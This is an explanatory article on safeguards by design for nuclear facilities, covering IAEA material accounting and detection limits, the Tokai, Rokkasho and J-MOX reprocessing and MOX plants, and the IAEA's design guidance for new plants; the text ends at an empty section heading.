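# Safeguards by design: building safety, security and verification into new nuclear facilities

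## What safety, security and safeguards ask of a nuclear building

Safeguards by design means planning a nuclear facility, from the first concept drawings onward, so that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can verify its peaceful use. Safeguards are the measures by which they check that a state does not use nuclear material or facilities for weapons. Designers also have to provide for safety, which means preventing accidents and limiting their harm to people and the environment, and for security (or physical protection), which means preventing, detecting and stopping theft or sabotage. Engineers who consider safety, security and safeguards together call them "3S".

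### One hall, three sets of demands

Safety, security and safeguards all apply in the hall where a power station keeps its spent fuel. Most power reactors are light water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the core. Their fuel comes in assemblies, which are bundles of metal rods with uranium pellets inside. After a few years in the core, an assembly has given up most of its useful energy, and the operator moves it under water to a deep pool, where it stands upright in a rack. The spent assembly still gives off heat and dangerous radiation. It also contains plutonium, formed from uranium in the core, which a state could separate chemically and use in a weapon.

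Safety engineers care most about the water in the pool. It carries off the heat and shields the people on the deck above, so they want a pool that does not leak and pumps that keep running through a power cut. They also want racks that hold the assemblies far enough apart to rule out a chain reaction. They plan for hazards that nobody intends, such as earthquakes, broken pumps and tired operators.

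Security planners have to plan for deliberate attacks. A thief might want the material, and a saboteur might want to drain the pool or wreck its cooling. Either could be an employee with a valid pass. The planners want thick walls, few doors, control over who comes in, and guards who arrive in time. How strong these defenses have to be depends on the design basis threat, the official description of the attackers.

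International inspectors have to consider that the host state itself might divert nuclear material. The state commands or licenses the guards, regulates the operator and reports the accounts, so a government that wanted the plutonium would not need to break in. It could tell the operator to remove some fuel assemblies, put dummies in their places and alter the records to match. *Improving the Safeguardability of Nuclear Facilities* (Bjornard, Bari and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes international safeguards, which deal with diversion by a state, from a state's own material controls and physical security, which defend against terrorists or agents of another country.

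Safeguards also rely on detection more than prevention. Inspectors cannot stop a government from taking its own fuel, but they can make it likely that other governments find out soon. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary cautions readers not to confuse the deterrent effect of early detection with the way national physical protection deters theft and sabotage.

Inspectors often need simple things from the spent fuel hall. Spent fuel under water gives off a blue glow called Cerenkov light, and an inspector on the bridge over the pool can use an image intensifier to tell irradiated fuel from other objects, provided the device points straight down at each assembly. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Nuclear Reactors* (2014) therefore recommends storage racks in a single layer with nothing overhanging them, lamps whose spectrum does not overlap with the glow, and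 water that is transparent to both ultraviolet and visible light. It also recommends that the return pipe for the cooling water, which the plant needs for safety anyway, enter the pool where it will not cause thermal turbulence near the fuel, because turbulence can make the glow shimmer.

Guards and inspectors both prefer a hall with few openings, but other needs have to be negotiated. For example, some inspection instruments have to go into the pool, so the plant's radiation protection rules apply. Under an IAEA safety requirement for power plants, designers must integrate safety, security and the state's nuclear accounting so that none compromises another.

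The IAEA applies safeguards under binding agreements but, as Bjornard and colleagues note, only advises on safety and security. Most states have a comprehensive agreement, which covers all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as having nuclear weapons have voluntary offer agreements instead, and the IAEA's conclusions for them concern only material in selected facilities, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. One consequence is that engineers in those countries tend to know little about safeguards, even when their companies hope to export, as Whitlock, Newton and Lee observe in *Safeguards by Design*.

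### How inspectors follow the fuel

Inspection starts with accounting for nuclear material, so the operator and the IAEA divide a plant into material balance areas. They draw each area so that they can determine how much material is inside it and how much crosses its boundary. A light water reactor can be a single area. It contains key measurement points, where material is in a form that can be counted or measured. A typical reactor has three for stock (the fresh fuel store, the core and the spent fuel pool) and four for flow: fuel arriving, fuel going into the core, fuel moving from core to pool, and fuel leaving the site. Inspectors compare the whole inventory with the operator's records once a year and make smaller checks in between.

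Between inspectors' visits, seals and cameras monitor the facility. A seal shows afterwards that somebody has opened something, but it does not keep anyone out. Passive seals close a loop of wire or optical fibre and carry unique numbers and markings, so that a state cannot swap in a copy unnoticed. Active seals have a battery and a circuit that logs every opening and closing. Cameras record the pool and the reactor hall from tamper-indicating boxes with their own backup power. At most light water reactors, a seal also closes the core for the whole operating period. This guards against misuse, which is the undeclared production of material in a declared facility. A state might otherwise put uranium targets into the core and later recover plutonium from them.

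The purpose of all this equipment is continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that what inspectors have verified has not changed. If the record is intact, they can accept last year's measurement. If a camera fails for a night, they may have to measure again, which can be very hard for fuel inside a closed storage cask. Where re-verification is difficult, the IAEA normally uses two measures at once, chosen so that a single fault or trick cannot defeat both. A broken seal or a gap in the video does not prove that any material is missing. According to the 2022 edition of its glossary, the IAEA settles that question by measuring the material itself.

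Seals on a building's known openings are little use if it has another that inspectors don't know about. Inspectors therefore carry out design information verification, checking that the facility has been built and is being used as described in the design information the state must supply. They may photograph the formwork before the concrete goes in. Later they walk through the finished building with detailed plans, looking for features missing from them. The agency keeps the right to do this until it has confirmed that the plant is decommissioned, with the nuclear material gone and the essential equipment removed or disabled.

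### How much, and how soon

To judge how large a loss of nuclear material matters, the IAEA uses the significant quantity, the approximate amount for which the possibility of making one nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. It includes an allowance for processing losses, so it differs from a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

It also needs to know how quickly a loss matters, and for this it estimates conversion times, the time a state would need to turn each material into metal weapon components. The IAEA glossary gives these values:

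| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg plutonium | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium oxide, or fresh fuel containing plutonium | 8 kg plutonium | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg plutonium | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched below 20% | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

These times assume that the state has already built and tested its conversion plants and finished the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. They exclude transport and final assembly. The IAEA uses these estimates to derive its timeliness goals, which set how soon its checks should detect a sudden removal of material. An annual inventory alone would come too late for the plutonium in a spent fuel pool, and far too late for plutonium powder, so how often inspectors or their instruments must check depends on the material's form. A state could instead take small amounts throughout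 the year. The main check against this is the annual balance, and its effectiveness depends greatly on the type of plant.

### Counting assemblies and weighing powder

At a reactor, inspectors count. An assembly has a number, stays closed and is either present or absent, so under item accounting the ledger and the pool should agree exactly. A discrepancy of one assembly calls for an investigation. (Equipment for replacing single rods weakens the method, because an assembly can then keep its number and lose part of its contents.)

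Counting does not expose a good dummy, so inspectors also measure a random sample. For a group of *N* similar items, the IAEA's formula for the sample size is

*n* = *N* × (1 − β^(1/*D*))

where β is the accepted chance of missing the diversion and *D* is the number of items a state would have to take to get the amount in question. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pool holds 600 assemblies with 4 kg of plutonium in each. Two assemblies make a significant quantity, so *D* is 2. For an even chance of picking at least one dummy the inspectors must check 176 assemblies, and for a 90% chance 411, assuming their instruments never err. Numbers like these explain the affection for seals.

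Plants that process powder, liquid or gas have to weigh, sample and analyse, and each of those steps carries some error. This is bulk accounting. At the end of each period the operator closes the balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A hypothetical plant receives plutonium in solution and ships it as powder. It starts the year with 10 kg, receives 100 kg, ships 98 kg and finds 11.6 kg at the closing inventory. According to its records it should have 12 kg, so 0.4 kg is unaccounted for. At an item facility the difference should be zero. At this plant a non-zero difference is normal even if nobody has taken anything, so the 0.4 kg has to be judged against the measurement error.

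Suppose, for simplicity, that all the error comes from measuring the receipts, which arrive in batches of 1 kg. Each measurement has a random error of 10 grams. The instrument's calibration is uncertain by another 1%, which shifts every measurement in the same direction. Over 100 batches, the random errors largely cancel and come to 0.1 kg (10 grams times the square root of 100), while the calibration error accumulates to 1 kg (1% of 100 kg). The balance therefore has a standard deviation, the usual measure of scatter, of about 1 kg, so measurement error alone could easily explain a gap of 0.4 kg.

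With ten times the throughput, the random part grows only about threefold, but the calibration part grows tenfold to 10 kg, which is already more than a significant quantity.

How big must a loss be before inspectors can rely on seeing it? A common rule puts it at about 3.3 standard deviations. If nothing is missing, the results scatter around zero in a bell curve, and an alarm set at 1.645 standard deviations will go off falsely 5% of the time. A real loss shifts the whole curve upward. For 95% of the shifted curve to lie beyond the alarm level, its centre has to sit another 1.645 standard deviations above that level, which makes 3.29 in all. For the invented plant the rule gives:

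| Plutonium received in the period | Standard deviation of the balance | Loss detectable with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kg | 1.0 kg | 3.3 kg |
| 240 kg | 2.4 kg | 7.9 kg |
| 1,000 kg | 10 kg | 33 kg |

At around 240 kg, measurement uncertainty starts to hide the loss of a full significant quantity. The example is a fair one, since the IAEA glossary lists 1% as the expected uncertainty in closing the balance of a plutonium reprocessing plant and 0.5% for a plant that makes plutonium fuel. These values date back to operating experience in the 1970s. The rule is also somewhat lenient. Every false alarm has to be investigated, and the glossary gives 1% as a typical false alarm rate. At that rate, the detectable loss rises to about four standard deviations, or 40 kg for the largest plant in the table.

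Better instruments lower these numbers, but the remaining calibration error still grows in proportion to throughput. Closing the balance more often helps detect a sudden removal, because less material passes through between inventories, but a calibration error that persists from month to month can still mask a slow diversion. A state might also falsify the ledger so that the balance closes perfectly, and then only the inspectors' own measurements of the containers would reveal it. A bulk plant therefore needs to be laid out with good measurement points, pipes and filters that trap little material, and seals and cameras to detect diversions that the accounting would miss.

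### What a designer can supply

Whitlock and colleagues, who are IAEA staff, define safeguards by design as integrating international safeguards requirements into a facility's design process, from initial planning through construction and operation to decommissioning. It is voluntary and adds no legal duty. Bjornard and colleagues use the term for a broader process that also covers national material accounting, physical protection and safety. National accounting matters because the IAEA verifies accounts that the state's own system produces, so a plant with poor accounting will be hard to safeguard even if its cameras are well placed. Some governments dislike the broader definition because they fear it will blur separate legal frameworks. According to Whitlock and colleagues, the IAEA responds that the integration is purely a matter of engineering practice.

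Safeguardability is the related property of the building: how readily its design allows effective and affordable safeguards. A designer can raise it without knowing which instruments the IAEA will eventually choose. Nobody can fix the exact position of a camera before the layout is final, but anybody can foresee that it will need light, power and a cable. Most of the advice in the IAEA's reactor guide is of this kind:

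- Space for equipment, ideally one room that inspectors can lock, away from heat, damp and dust. Some spare room helps, because instruments change over a plant's lifetime.
- Enough light for cameras and people, and sight lines that the fuel crane does not block.
- Reliable power with battery or generator backup, so that a blackout does not break continuity of knowledge.
- Cable routes, including ready-made passages through the containment, the strong structure around the reactor.
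- As few openings as possible through which fuel could pass, since each one needs a seal or a camera.
- Identifiers on every fuel item that an inspector can read without moving the fuel.
- Clear labels on safeguards equipment in English and the operator's language, which keep a technician from switching off a camera by accident.

The IAEA estimates that, with early attention, safeguards can cost as little as 0.1% of a nuclear power plant's capital cost. Inspectors at power plants mostly count items, so the estimate is a poor guide to costs at plants that handle nuclear material as powder or solution. Cable passages show the benefit of acting early more clearly. Adding a hole in the containment costs almost nothing while the plant is still on paper. Once the concrete has set, a crew has to drill through a safety structure, and the owner has to ask whether the change affects the plant's licence.

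## Rokkasho: safeguards fitted into plutonium plants under construction

Reprocessing turns one of the easiest inspection jobs into one of the hardest. Spent fuel arrives as numbered assemblies that inspectors can count. Machines behind heavy shielding then cut it up and dissolve it in acid, and chemical processes separate the plutonium and uranium from the waste. From the dissolver onward, inspectors have to follow liquid through tanks and pipes in rooms that nobody can enter. Japan built a reprocessing plant at Tokai and has nearly finished a much larger one at Rokkasho, in the north of its main island. The IAEA had almost no say in the design of the Tokai plant, but it began work on Rokkasho several years before construction started.

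### Tokai, where safeguards came afterwards

The Tokai plant opened in 1978 and could process about 100 tonnes of spent fuel a year. In the 1970s, states had to send the IAEA a plant's design information only six months before start-up, when the building already stood and crews were probably testing it. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) describes what followed. Ehinger worked at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US, and Johnson was a former IAEA inspector who had worked at Tokai and then on the agency's plans for Rokkasho.

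Whenever Tokai was running, inspectors covered it around the clock, one to a shift, and more came for the monthly inventory check. The United States convened a research programme that explored better instruments and methods, and in 1987 the IAEA began an improvement plan that ran for about ten years. The plan listed 28 needs and showed that the agency did not understand the plant's operations well enough, and that neither the builders nor the operators had made safeguards a priority. Early attempts to retrofit equipment had produced unusable or inadequate systems.

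Much of the difficulty at Tokai was physical. The tank gauges had no computer interface, so the plant needed new ones. Ehinger and Johnson describe laying data lines in a finished plant as nearly impossible. The IAEA also wanted equipment that could take samples without an inspector present, but installing an acceptable system would have been too intrusive and expensive.

Accounting also improved slowly. Researchers had studied near-real-time accountancy at Tokai since 1978. In this method, the operator closes the material balance at short intervals while the plant runs, instead of waiting for the annual stocktaking. It came into use only in 1991, and one major problem was that the operator lacked reliable figures for its own measurement errors.

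### Preparing for a plant eight times the size

In the 1980s Japan decided to build a plant at Rokkasho to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. The IAEA had never safeguarded anything like it, and other governments doubted that the agency could. From 1988 to 1992 a forum called LASCAR, short for Large Scale Reprocessing, studied how to safeguard such plants. It included more than 50 experts from France, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States, with representatives of the European Commission and the IAEA. Japan's government paid for most of it.

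LASCAR recommended that Japan provide design information early and that the IAEA use near-real-time accountancy, unattended monitoring and an on-site laboratory. It preferred that inspectors have their own instruments, but accepted that they could share the operator's where money or space was short. Inspectors would then have to authenticate the data by confirming that the readings came from the stated instrument and that nobody had altered them.

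The IAEA set up a project office for Rokkasho in 1991, two years before construction began. Its inspectors did work there that had been impossible at Tokai. They traced critical pipe runs before the operator closed the cells, the shielded rooms that hold the process equipment. They reviewed hundreds of vessels and identified just under 100 as relevant to safeguards. For the most important of these, they followed three full calibration runs, in which workers added measured amounts of liquid and recorded how the gauges responded. The European Commission's research centre at Ispra in Italy developed a laser scanner to record the shape of the pipework, so that inspectors could later check whether anyone had changed it.

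### Eight kilograms in 6.4 tonnes

Despite this preparation, the plant's scale remained a problem. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), in *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026), reports that the operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL), expects to separate 3.2 tonnes of plutonium from 400 tonnes of spent fuel. At its full capacity of 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, the plant would separate 6.4 tonnes of plutonium, or 800 significant quantities. One significant quantity, 8 kg, is therefore only 0.125% of the annual flow.

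The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 1% in the material balance of a reprocessing plant, or 64 kg of plutonium at Rokkasho. A loss would have to reach 3.29 standard deviations, about 211 kg or 26 significant quantities, for the annual balance to reveal it with 95% probability. Rokkasho went far beyond the agency's experience, as the same calculation for two earlier plants shows. The Karlsruhe plant in Germany, which ran from 1971 to 1990, was the first to need continuous inspection.

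| Plant | Spent fuel per year | Plutonium per year | 1% uncertainty | Loss detectable with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karlsruhe | 30 t | 0.3 t | 3 kg | 10 kg |
| Tokai | 100 t | 0.8 t | 8 kg | 26 kg |
| Rokkasho | 800 t | 6.4 t | 64 kg | 211 kg |

(The plutonium figure for Tokai assumes fuel with the same plutonium content as Rokkasho's.)

Rokkasho's instruments are better than the 1970s ones behind that 1%, but the total uncertainty would have to fall to about 0.04% for the annual balance to reveal the loss of 8 kg. During commissioning, the plant's best tank gauges measured volume to ±0.05%. The accounts also depend on the concentration of plutonium in the liquid, and measuring that adds further error.

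More frequent balances make a sudden removal easier to detect. If the plant ran steadily all year, about 175 kg of plutonium would pass through in ten days. With the same 1% uncertainty, a balance over those ten days could reveal a loss of about 6 kg, before allowing for errors in measuring what is still inside the equipment. But a state that diverted 8 kg evenly over the year would take only 0.22 kg in each ten-day period, too little to distinguish from measurement error.

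According to *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (Johnson and Ehinger, 2010), the LASCAR forum recognised that the available measurements could not reliably detect the diversion of a significant quantity of plutonium in time, or the misuse of a large reprocessing plant. Safeguards at Rokkasho therefore centred on monitoring the whole process. Inspectors would still check the material accounts, but also whether the plant was running as the operator declared.

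### Watching the liquid

Solution monitoring is the core of the system. Air flows slowly down thin tubes into each tank and bubbles out of the ends. The deeper and denser the liquid, the more pressure the air needs to escape, so gauges outside the shielding can measure level and density without touching the liquid. The calibration runs provide the conversion from level to volume. The 12 most important vessels have independent high-accuracy gauges. For another 80, the inspectors receive a copy of the signal from the operator's sensors.

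Software then looks for anomalies by comparing each filling or emptying with a reference pattern and checking that the volume leaving one tank matches the volume arriving in the next. In a hypothetical example, a tank holds 1,000 litres with 200 grams of plutonium in each litre, so taking 8 kg means removing 40 litres. A gauge accurate to 0.05% can detect a change of half a litre, so it would show the drop if someone took all 40 litres at once, and there would be no matching rise elsewhere. Removing 0.11 litres a day would also yield 8 kg in a year, but the gauge would probably miss the loss on any single day.

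Monitoring also makes it harder for an operator to deceive inspectors. At Karlsruhe, inspectors copied readings by hand from the paper charts of 25 tanks. The data came from the operator and nobody had authenticated them, but Ehinger and Johnson observe that faking many charts consistently would have taken great effort.

Tank gauges do not measure plutonium concentration, so inspectors still need samples. The plant sends a small evacuated vial through pneumatic tubes at 20 metres a second to one of 23 sampling benches, where a needle pierces the vial and fills it from the chosen tank. Detectors along the tubes record the vial's route and flight time, which helps show that it came from the right place and that nobody swapped it on the way. The vial then goes to an on-site laboratory that the IAEA shares with Japan's inspectorate. Without this laboratory, inspectors would have to ship dried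 samples to the agency's laboratory near Vienna and wait for the results.

The sampling benches cannot draw from many tanks at once, so inspectors could not have collected enough random samples at a monthly inventory check to verify the stock. They settled on smaller checks about every ten days. The operator schedules each one when most of the plutonium is in tanks that can be measured. Some is always in evaporators and in the tall columns where solvents separate the metals, so JNFL built scale models of both to work out how to calculate their contents.

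The plant has more than 50 measurement or monitoring systems and about 70 surveillance cameras. They track the material from the spent fuel pool to the store for finished powder, a mixture of plutonium and uranium oxides known as MOX. The sealed boxes where the solution becomes powder are fitted with 142 neutron detectors, which estimate how much plutonium each box contains. Other detectors compare slow and fast neutrons to confirm that a waste canister holds solid glass and no liquid. Inspectors also track neptunium, another element in spent fuel, through the process. If it turns up somewhere the operator did not declare, the plant may not be running as declared.

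### Could a large diversion still go unseen?

Greenpeace's *Planning for failure* (2004) argues that the safeguards planned for Rokkasho could not detect the diversion or theft of large quantities of plutonium each year. The arithmetic would support this claim if the annual balance were the only check.

Ehinger and Johnson write that everyone involved in the system had "always recognized" the weakness of the accounting measurements, and they point to process monitoring as the answer. They wrote as two specialists, one of them retired from the IAEA, and their account is not the agency's formal reply to Greenpeace. Process monitoring is still a reasonable answer to the threat of a sudden removal, because someone who took tens of kilograms at once would have to falsify gauge readings, neutron detector data, samples and camera footage so that they all agreed.

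The answer is weaker for a slow loss that stays within every instrument's margin of error. Johnson and Ehinger describe "added assurance" but give no probability for it. Nobody has yet seen the system work through a year at full capacity.

### What the early start did not secure

Japan gave the IAEA preliminary design features very early, but the agency could rarely get them changed because JNFL's contracts made design changes very difficult. The plant followed a French design similar to the one at La Hague, and Johnson later described it as "pretty much cast in stone" in an interview with Cohen in *Safeguards for Reprocessing*. Because it started early, the IAEA did get monitoring instruments built into the plant that Johnson said nobody could have retrofitted, but it had to accept the layout and the inflexible sampling system.

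The IAEA was partly responsible for the lost opportunity. When the drawings arrived, it could not yet say what equipment it needed, or even what its overall approach would be. Ehinger and Johnson think this was to be expected at a plant with no precedent. Turnover probably added to the difficulty, as the project had five heads between 1991 and 2006.

Testing before construction caught some problems but not all. The first precise measurement in the plant takes place in the tank that receives the dissolved fuel, and Japanese engineers built an exact copy of this tank at a demonstration facility. The real tank had sheaths around its bubbling tubes to hold them steady during mixing. During commissioning, engineers found that air collected under the sheaths and distorted the pressure readings. The operator had to cut off the sheaths at great cost.

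The inspectors' central computer system, which had to combine JNFL's declarations with data from instruments all over the plant, came much too late. By the time its designers had settled its requirements, meeting them meant costly changes to both the format of JNFL's declarations and the way JNFL sent them.

Equipment shared by the operator and the inspectors caused the most persistent trouble. LASCAR had expected joint use to save money and space. But an instrument that suits the operator may be of little use to an inspector, who must allow for the operator and the state colluding to deceive the agency. The inspector needs to know that the signal comes from the right sensor and that nobody has changed it on the way. The operator must also not see the inspectors' results before declaring its own, since it could adjust the declaration to match.

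The IAEA can meet these needs with sealed cabinets, protected cables and digital signatures on the data. It can also compare readings from neighbouring tanks or take a random sample at short notice. Most of the shared systems at Rokkasho originally had little or no such protection, and adding it later raised their cost significantly. The IAEA gave up on joint use of one instrument, which measures plutonium in waste drums, because it could not justify the cost of authentication.

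Ehinger and Johnson conclude that separate instruments owned by the IAEA might have been cheaper, although lack of space will always force some sharing. *Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant*, a conference paper by staff of JNFL and the French-owned company Orano Federal Services, is more favourable to sharing. It describes splitting signals from operator equipment as an established way to supply inspectors with data, and says JNFL studied the method as part of an effort to cut installation and maintenance costs. The two accounts may differ because the operator saves money when one sensor replaces two, but the inspectorate has to pay to make sure it can trust the shared sensor.

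### Who paid

Japan's government paid about 60% of the cost of the safeguards project, including instruments and installation, according to Johnson. The IAEA and JNFL also contributed funds, and other governments provided much of the development work and some of the equipment through their support programmes. Johnson put the cost of the whole plant at $31 billion but gave no total for the safeguards, so their cost cannot be compared with the 0.1% of capital cost that the IAEA estimates for power plants. Johnson and Ehinger think that the IAEA cannot afford the burden of safeguarding a large reprocessing plant and that the operator should bear the largest share.

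An operator that can pass on its costs has less reason to resist them. Japanese utilities must pay a reprocessing fee for the spent fuel they produce each year, whether or not the plant runs (Suzuki 2023, *Rokkasho Redux*), so their customers cover the cost of delays. These customers presumably also pay JNFL's share of the safeguards bill.

Some of the spending replaces labour. Johnson estimated that the central computer system, which collects data from the monitoring instruments, would reduce the number of inspectors needed during full operation by four or five. Rokkasho is a long way from Vienna, which made unattended equipment more attractive than it might have been at a plant in central Europe.

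### J-MOX and the problem of being early

The powder from Rokkasho is meant for J-MOX, a plant on the same site that will make it into reactor fuel. J-MOX will handle up to 130 tonnes of uranium and plutonium a year on a fully automated production line. The IAEA started its safeguards project there in 2005, five years before construction began. *J-MOX Project* (Chew, Emmer and colleagues, about 2024), a paper by staff of the IAEA, the Japanese inspectorate and JNFL, describes the work.

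The plan calls for more than 20 unattended systems to measure nuclear material and more than 50 cameras. Each belongs to the IAEA, the Japanese inspectorate or JNFL, and many serve more than one of them. The three parties approve shared instruments through a joint technical committee, which has reviewed requirements, designs and test plans since 2006 and must approve each instrument before it moves to the next stage. They have also standardised components and data software so that systems from different suppliers work together. JNFL has led IAEA staff on virtual tours of the unbuilt rooms to agree on where equipment should go.

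Authentication still takes work. JNFL will own a system that measures the plutonium left in the sealed process boxes. When Chew and colleagues wrote, the IAEA was still determining how to split the system's signals securely. But it was working on this before anyone had installed the detectors.

J-MOX also shows that early safeguards plans can become outdated. Construction began in October 2010 and stopped in 2011 after the Fukushima accident. For most of the next decade, JNFL could build little more than foundations and a utilities building while it waited for approval under new safety rules. Work on the main building resumed in September 2022. By then the IAEA's cost estimates, which assumed a start in 2012, were badly out of date, and the agency was revising a safeguards approach first drafted in 2006. The IAEA cannot install its equipment until the safety regulator has approved the relevant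 parts of the plant. If it delivers the equipment too early, hardware may deteriorate in storage and software may be obsolete when the plant starts operating. Cameras are the exception, because the agency can use them elsewhere and replace them later.

### Both plants in late 2026

Neither plant was finished in the autumn of 2026. Rokkasho was originally due in 1997, and JNFL has postponed it 27 times (Jiji Press, *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant*, 2026). Equipment problems caused most of the early delays, including trouble with the furnace that melts radioactive waste into glass, and the safety review after Fukushima caused the later ones. By July 2024, construction was about 99% complete at Rokkasho and 17% complete at J-MOX (Aomori Prefecture, 2024).

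The latest postponement, in August 2024, moved completion of Rokkasho to the fiscal year ending in March 2027 and J-MOX to the following fiscal year, according to World Nuclear News's *Further delay to Japanese reprocessing and MOX plants* (2024). The Rokkasho date now looks doubtful. Aomori's governor said in spring 2026 that the plant "will definitely be delayed" again. JNFL finished presenting its design rules to the regulator in June but in September was still preparing the amended application that the regulator has to approve, according to the record of the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *592nd review meeting* (2026).

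Under JNFL's January 2026 plan, Rokkasho would increase its output gradually after completion, reprocessing its first 70 tonnes of fuel between October 2027 and March 2028 and reaching 400 tonnes a year, half its capacity, in fiscal 2030. J-MOX would make its first fuel that same year, containing 2 tonnes of plutonium. Inspectors have applied IAEA safeguards at Rokkasho since test operations started on 31 March 2006, although the plant has never entered commercial service.

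## The IAEA's design guidance and the national programmes behind it

Japan chose to bring the IAEA into the planning of Rokkasho. For most new plants, the agency relies on the state's duty to report, which starts only when somebody decides to build. Since 2008 the IAEA and several governments have tried to reach designers earlier through published guidance, research programmes and direct talks with reactor companies, but designers remain largely free to ignore these efforts.

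### What a state must report, and when

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state must give the IAEA design information for every nuclear facility. The deadline for a new facility is in Code 3.1 of the subsidiary arrangements, a more detailed document.

Until 1992, the standard wording of Code 3.1 required states to submit the completed design questionnaire no later than 180 days before nuclear material arrived, the late deadline that had caused trouble at Tokai. The rule also allowed a state to build most of a plant without telling anyone. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq found several large nuclear facilities at an advanced stage of construction. Iraq had been under no firm obligation to report them, because none was yet within 180 days of receiving nuclear material.

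In November 1991 the IAEA's staff proposed that states report a new plant as soon as they decided to build it. Most governments on the agency's Board supported the aim, but some had practical concerns. Germany, Canada and others thought it would be hard to tell which information was relevant so early in a project. India and Zaire considered early information too trivial and too expensive to collect. Bulgaria pointed out that foreign companies sometimes help design a plant and would have to agree to share what they knew. Brazil, also speaking for Argentina, suggested sending the information in stages.

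Under the text the Board approved in 1992, the state sends preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build a plant, authorises its construction or decides to modify it. It sends more as the design develops, and the completed questionnaire is due no later than 180 days before construction starts. The previous deadline was 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so for a plant that takes ten years to build, the change brings the deadline forward by about ten years. The change did not take effect everywhere at once, because the Board could only call on states to amend their own subsidiary arrangements.

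This was a big improvement for inspectors, but the decision to build still comes late for a designer. Whitlock and colleagues observe that seals and cameras added at that point typically have to be retrofitted into an existing design. An engineering rule of thumb helps explain why this is expensive. According to Bjornard and colleagues, the conceptual design phase often uses about 8% of a system's life-cycle cost, but the concept chosen in it commits 70–80%. The IAEA's reactor guide illustrates the same point with a hypothetical project in which the cost of correcting a design rises by orders of magnitude between the concept and operation. Both sets of figures come from experience with large engineering projects in general, not from measurements of what late safeguards changes have cost at nuclear plants.

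The safeguards agreement also places the duty to report on the host state and not on the company designing the reactor, even though that company may be in another country. The company may finish its design before it has found a customer, in which case there is no host state to report anything.

Small modular reactors make the problem worse. They usually produce up to about 300 megawatts of electricity, and companies want to build them largely in factories. The IAEA has usually begun developing its safeguards approach for a plant when the state first declared the design. Whitlock and colleagues explain that this left enough time because reactors took a decade or more to build and resembled ones the agency already knew. Many small reactors use unfamiliar technology, and their developers hope to build them much faster.

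### A workshop and eight volumes

In autumn 2008 the IAEA invited governments, the European Commission and the nuclear industry to a workshop in Vienna on design features that make safeguards easier. Bjornard and colleagues report that the participants asked the agency to give designers its existing safeguards documents immediately, to set up expert groups and to publish guidelines for each type of facility. They also drew up a timeline that ran from high-level guidelines to detailed requirements and specifications.

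The guidelines followed over the next decade or so. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in Nuclear Facility Design and Construction* (2013) is a 22-page general introduction that explains the principles, costs and benefits to companies that may know little about safeguards. The reactor volume came out in 2014, with help from the support programmes of 12 countries and the European Commission. The IAEA published volumes on uranium conversion and fuel fabrication in 2017, on spent fuel management in 2018, and on enrichment and reprocessing in 2019, decades after the Rokkasho reprocessing plant was designed.

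An eighth volume covers radioactive waste facilities and the forms in which operators store the waste. According to Foro Nuclear's *International Safeguards in the Design of Radioactive Waste Management Programmes*, early planning is especially important for waste because the IAEA can end safeguards on the nuclear material in some kinds of it. An operator's choice of waste form could therefore affect whether inspectors have to keep verifying that material.

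The IAEA never issued detailed specifications, and its reactor guide describes safeguards by design as "at its core a dialogue, not a set of specifications". This is because the IAEA now tailors safeguards to each state, after analysing how that state could obtain material for a weapon, whereas it used to apply more or less the same measures at every facility of a given type. Two identical reactors in different countries may therefore have different safeguards, and a vendor cannot know in advance exactly what its customers will need.

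Bjornard and colleagues warn that project management systems do not allow designers to act without written requirements. A cable passage that isn't in the requirements is easy to cut when the budget gets tight. The guide offers a questionnaire for finding weaknesses in a design and a spreadsheet of points to consider, but a project manager still has to decide what to adopt.

### The reactor guide, stage by stage

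The reactor guide divides a plant's life into six stages:

| Stage | Designer and operator | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Make sure the IAEA knows about the design; look for features that could make safeguards difficult | May study how the plant will work and suggest possible measures |
| Basic design | Check that the plant has room, power and cabling for instruments | Makes a first definition of material balance areas and key measurement points |
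| Final design | Review the detailed plans with the IAEA; prepare the design questionnaire | Reviews the plans and confirms that its equipment can do its job |
| Construction | Build to the specifications; report changes that affect safeguards | Checks the building against the design, records it as built and tests equipment |
| Operation | Start the plant and test its systems | Confirms that the documents match the plant and that its equipment works |
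| Decommissioning | Shut down, clean up and dismantle the plant | Verifies that the nuclear material has gone, confirms that essential equipment no longer works or has left the site, and ends safeguards |

The state's safeguards authority also takes part, because it is the IAEA's official contact. If the designer and the operator are in different countries, each may deal with a different authority. Once the operator chooses a site, the host country's authority becomes the official contact. A vendor may therefore spend years talking to the IAEA through a government that will have no role at the finished plant.

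The guide says that someone should also check during basic design that the plant offers no unmonitored way to divert material or misuse the reactor, but it does not say who. For a familiar light water reactor, it says a new analysis is unlikely to be worth the cost, since existing safeguards already cover the known scenarios. For a novel design, it suggests that the designers work with the state and the IAEA to consider how a state might carry out a diversion and how it might hide one. For example, a state could borrow fuel assemblies from another site to replace the missing ones before an inspection. Inspectors can counter this by visiting both sites at the same time.

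Designers can also help the IAEA list the equipment the plant cannot run without. Inspectors use this list during the plant's life to judge whether the plant can operate, and during decommissioning to confirm that nobody could restart it.

The IAEA should have its instruments working before any nuclear material arrives, so that it can use the first delivery to calibrate or test them. At a large plant, that delivery may come more than a decade after the first talks, and many of the people involved will have changed jobs. The guide therefore recommends that everyone share a single file of safeguards documents. The turnover of project heads at Rokkasho supports this advice.

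### The American programme

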